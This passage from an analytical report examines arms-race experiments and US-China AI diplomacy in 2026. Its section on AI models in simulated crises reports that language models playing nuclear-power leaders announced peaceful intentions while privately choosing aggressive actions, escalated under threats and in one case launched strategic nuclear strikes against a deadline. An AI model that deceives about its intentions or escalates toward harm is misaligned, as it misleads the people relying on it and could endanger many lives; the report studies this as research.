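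*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added an arms race. The experiment put 228 Australian students in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could buy a "rocket" for A$1, and in any round a player could spend A$1.50 to strike. A strike worked only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim. If they had equal numbers, it destroyed both. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy a rocket or strike, by backward induction from the last round.

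| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which somebody struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
| Each player sees only their own | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

Hiding the rockets prevented most attacks. In 16 of the hidden pairs one player got ahead, but nobody in those pairs attacked, presumably because the leader couldn't be sure of leading. Players still spent about as much on the arms race as before. These results support the idea that doubt about strength can deter an attack. They also suggest that a government that published its AI capabilities to calm a rival might show the rival when to attack.

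Small leads were the most dangerous. When rockets were visible, a strike came in 9 of the 17 pairs that became unequal as soon as one player led by a single rocket. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still that small. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player who is far ahead can wait, because the other would need several rounds to catch up.

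In the version with trade, the players also bargained over A$7 in every round, but lost this chance once either of them struck. The share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70% to 27%. Trade makes continued peace more valuable and so should raise the players' tolerance, but Abbink and colleagues point out that the European powers traded heavily before the First World War.

One result doesn't fit the claim that people attack only from fear. When rockets were visible, three players struck in the last round, although they had nothing left to fear and the strike cost them money. By this report's count, only five players had a lead at that point, including these three. None of the three wrote afterwards that they had enjoyed hurting the other player, and five people who had kept arming to the end aren't a fair sample. But willingness to attack may be more common among people who get into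 a position to do it than among people in general. Something similar could be true of governments that get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest.

The same three economists later studied a declining power that can fight a rising one before it grows too strong. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), the two bargain in two stages, and the rising power's chance of winning a war goes up after the first. Preventive wars were less frequent when that increase was smaller, when the rising power could commit itself to a later offer, and when the players could communicate or met repeatedly.

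### Whether fear spreads as far as the theory implies

In the button game, fear spread well beyond the few spiteful players, but about half of the players or more still held back, whereas in the chain of defensive racing everyone ends up racing. To test the chain directly, Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, turned Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race into a game with three types of player. She recruited 160 people, who each played once.

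The payoffs made building weapons the better choice for 10% of players whatever the other player did. Another 40% had a tolerance of 1.7%, so the 10% were enough to frighten them into building. In one version, the remaining half had a tolerance of 67%, so they could accept a 50% chance that the other player would build, and the chain could stop with half the players building. In the other version, Khan lowered their tolerance to 50%, which was meant to satisfy the multiplier condition and make everybody build. She found no significant difference in how many people built between the two versions.

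This result is only weak evidence against the theory. In the second version, a player with a tolerance of 50% who expects exactly half the others to build is indifferent, so holding back is still a best response. Lowering one cost in the game from 8 to 7 would have cut the tolerance to 33% and given these players a clear reason to build. Each version also had only 20 pairs, too few to detect a modest effect.

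Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's model of a provocateur, who in the game recommended a choice. More players chose the aggressive option in some versions with a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. She suggests that players may have ignored the recommendations.

Experiments on global games are closer to the theory. Khan reports that Cabrales and colleagues (2007) found behaviour converging on the predicted equilibrium, usually the risk-dominant one, after 50 rounds in their basic version, apparently through learning. The result did not hold in every version. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared games in which everybody knew the payoffs with games in which each player had only a private estimate. They found a small but significant difference, although the theory predicts a large one. People seem to behave in much the same way whether they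 all know the payoffs or have slightly imprecise private estimates.

Together, the evidence suggests that fear spreads a few steps at first and may spread further as players learn what others do. This is mildly encouraging for a first encounter between two governments, which would not have had 50 rounds of practice. It would be less encouraging if earlier disputes had taught them to expect the worst from each other.

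### Words and gestures in the laboratory

In the stag hunts that Charness studied, a written promise to cooperate usually worked, but his players knew each other's payoffs. Khan let players with hidden types write to each other before choosing. She reports in her abstract that communication reduced aggressive choices, even in the version designed to make an arms race certain. In one sentence of her introduction she reports the opposite, which looks like a slip but makes the finding harder to rely on. According to Khan, McDaniel (2011) let an informed player send messages to an uninformed one over 16 rounds, and found that the messages helped the informed player only when cooperating in the stag hunt carried little risk.

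Gestures that require a sacrifice have been tested more thoroughly. Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game with 321 subjects, mostly students, and collected 8,046 observations. They told each player the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second.

Peaceful players made up a little under 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when its stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Roughly half of all players were peaceful, so cooperation was weak evidence of peacefulness at the lowest stakes and much stronger evidence at the highest. As a rough guide, if a government puts the chance of a hostile rival at 20%, a gesture as informative as cooperation at the lowest stakes in this experiment would lower that to about 14%. One as informative as cooperation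 at the highest stakes would lower it to about 4%. Only the second would be enough for a pause under the running example's tolerance of 10%.

Few peaceful players were willing to make the expensive gesture. The payoffs favored cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two peaceful players should always have cooperated in the second round, but they cooperated much less often. When each had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a peaceful partner, two peaceful players ended in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at the intermediate stakes that should have worked best.

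Students whose mistakes cost them a dollar or less may behave differently from governments. Experiments on groups also give some reason to expect that experiments on individuals understate the problem. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, people tend to believe that groups are more competitive than individuals, and hold back less when groups meet. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, note earlier findings that belonging to a group makes people greedier.

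### AI models in simulated crises

Some researchers have replaced the students with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the rival, forecast its next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from total surrender to a thermonuclear launch.

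No model chose to accommodate the rival or withdraw. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and escalation was faster when both sides' threats were credible. Models also announced peaceful intentions while choosing aggressive actions. Large-scale nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Claude won all its games that had no time limit but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a limit and three quarters with one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in the open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when the deadline meant defeat. This fits the theory that restraint weakens as the last round approaches. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's behaviour in the open-ended games what it would do against a deadline.

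In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. The researchers measured how often a model chose the action that was best for both sides together.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
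|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

(The scores for chicken are flattering, because in many of those scenarios one side's giving way counted as just as good as both sides' restraint.)

Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like a self-interested player, cooperating in most stag hunts and few prisoner's dilemmas. Grok 4.1 Fast raced in nearly all of both. Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and three other models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always in a player's self-interest, than in the stag hunt, where only fear or doubt gives a reason to race. This pattern may come from their training rather than from calculation about the rival.

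Cobben and colleagues also changed the games to help the models cooperate, which improved the results by up to 31%. Adding a mediator worked best. When they used GPT-5.1 to decide which games could describe each risk, risks involving several parties fitted about three games on average. The same description of an AI race can therefore fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and a government reading a briefing on such a race would also have difficulty telling which game it describes.

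Neither study provides much evidence about how states behave. Each scenario in *GT-HarmBench* gives both sides' payoffs, so the only uncertainty is about what the rival will do, not what it wants. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, which gave the players little reason to look for a draw. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about crises, and may imitate it when told to lead a superpower. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not meaningfully distinguish between opponents with different characteristics, which is the judgement at issue here.

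The results matter more if governments take advice from such systems, and Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring this. A model that expects every rival to escalate could then make a conditional government behave like an undeterrable one. But any one study's results become outdated quickly. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were already out of service when Cobben and colleagues came to repeat their tests.

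### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

In September 2026 Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, and the two governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in name matters little. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he dislikes the usual term.

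Agreeing to talk is cheap talk, and any type of government could have done it. Suppose that 5% of governments are undeterrable, and that 90% of those would accept such a dialogue, against 99% of the rest. Acceptance then lowers the chance that a government is undeterrable only from 5% to 4.6%. This calculation and the next are illustrative. The announcements did create common knowledge that both governments were willing to discuss the risks in public, but neither committed its government to hold anything back if the other did.

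The two sides also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Setting it up carries almost no risk, but using it could do a government serious harm, because reporting an accident reveals what the government was building and that it lost control. Whether a government uses the channel could therefore reveal more about it than its agreement to have one. Suppose that after a serious accident an undeterrable government would report it 20% of the time, to protect a secret programme, while other governments would report it 80% of the time. A report would lower the chance that the government is undeterrable from 5% to 1.3%. If the rival learned of the accident from its spies and received no report, the chance would rise to 17%, which is enough to end a pause in the running example. As in the electronic mail game, a missing message becomes informative once there is a channel, whereas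 silence after an accident would have been normal before.

The channel could be more useful for keeping one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Any type of government, even one that can't be deterred, wants to avoid a war over an accident, so agreeing to the channel reveals little about what a government would do in a race.

The dialogue was due to continue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also said that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

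An undeterrable government would gladly exchange testing methods too, because it needs its own systems to work. Sharing them could harm it by revealing how its models work, but it chooses what to share. The exchange could still affect the race if one government is racing because it doubts the danger. That government may take test results more seriously once its own scientists have reproduced them.

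At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chinese officials could take this to mean that his government wants supremacy whatever the risk. But a conditional government that expected China to race would say the same, since rules binding only American companies would then hand over the lead. So would a president speaking mainly to American voters and investors. The remark would have revealed more if he had said whether he would accept guardrails that also bound China and that inspectors could check. Even that answer would not commit him to anything, but it would address whether his government wants supremacy or would accept mutual restraint.

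In the weeks before the announcement, prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter AI regulation. A company that would slow down if its competitors did has good reason to call for rules that bind them all, but so does a leading company that wants to slow its pursuers. Companies give up little by making such calls until a legislature acts on them. A company that slowed down on its own would give better evidence of its intentions. Even then, Beijing would learn about that company's intentions but not those of the American government, which could turn to a competitor.

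The trade talks may change incentives more than the statements about AI do. Trump and Xi also agreed on a "Board of Trade" to settle mutual tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, trade made attacks less common because an attack ended the trade. But the goods covered by the tariff cuts are by definition non-sensitive, and their value is small compared with what either government might expect from a decisive lead in AI.

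None of the announced steps requires either government to stop or delay an AI project. If each government admitted the other's inspectors to several of its largest data centres, or let them verify a long halt to its major training runs, the stakes might be comparable to the intermediate stakes in Yoder and Haynes's experiment.

### Reading a government's type

Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Measuring that misunderstanding would require knowing how a few leaders and their advisers privately judge each other. Yoder and Haynes were able to pay their players to state such beliefs honestly. Opinion polls can measure how the American and Chinese publics see each other, but the public will not decide whether to break a pause. Officials could be surveyed, but they would know that the rival might read their answers.

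Nobody has measured the probability that either government is undeterrable, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Even with 26 people in identical conditions, the plausible range for the share of spiteful players ran from almost zero to 20%. A pause would hold at some values in that range and fail at others. Estimating a 5% share to within two percentage points would take about 450 comparable cases. There have never been that many great powers, and no two were in the same position.

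A good estimate of a rival's preferences would also go out of date. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could see the race differently, so Beijing has to judge the next American government as well as this one. Xi and the people around him could change their minds too, particularly if AI came to seem decisive sooner than they expected. Frequent meetings give each side a chance to notice such changes. After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
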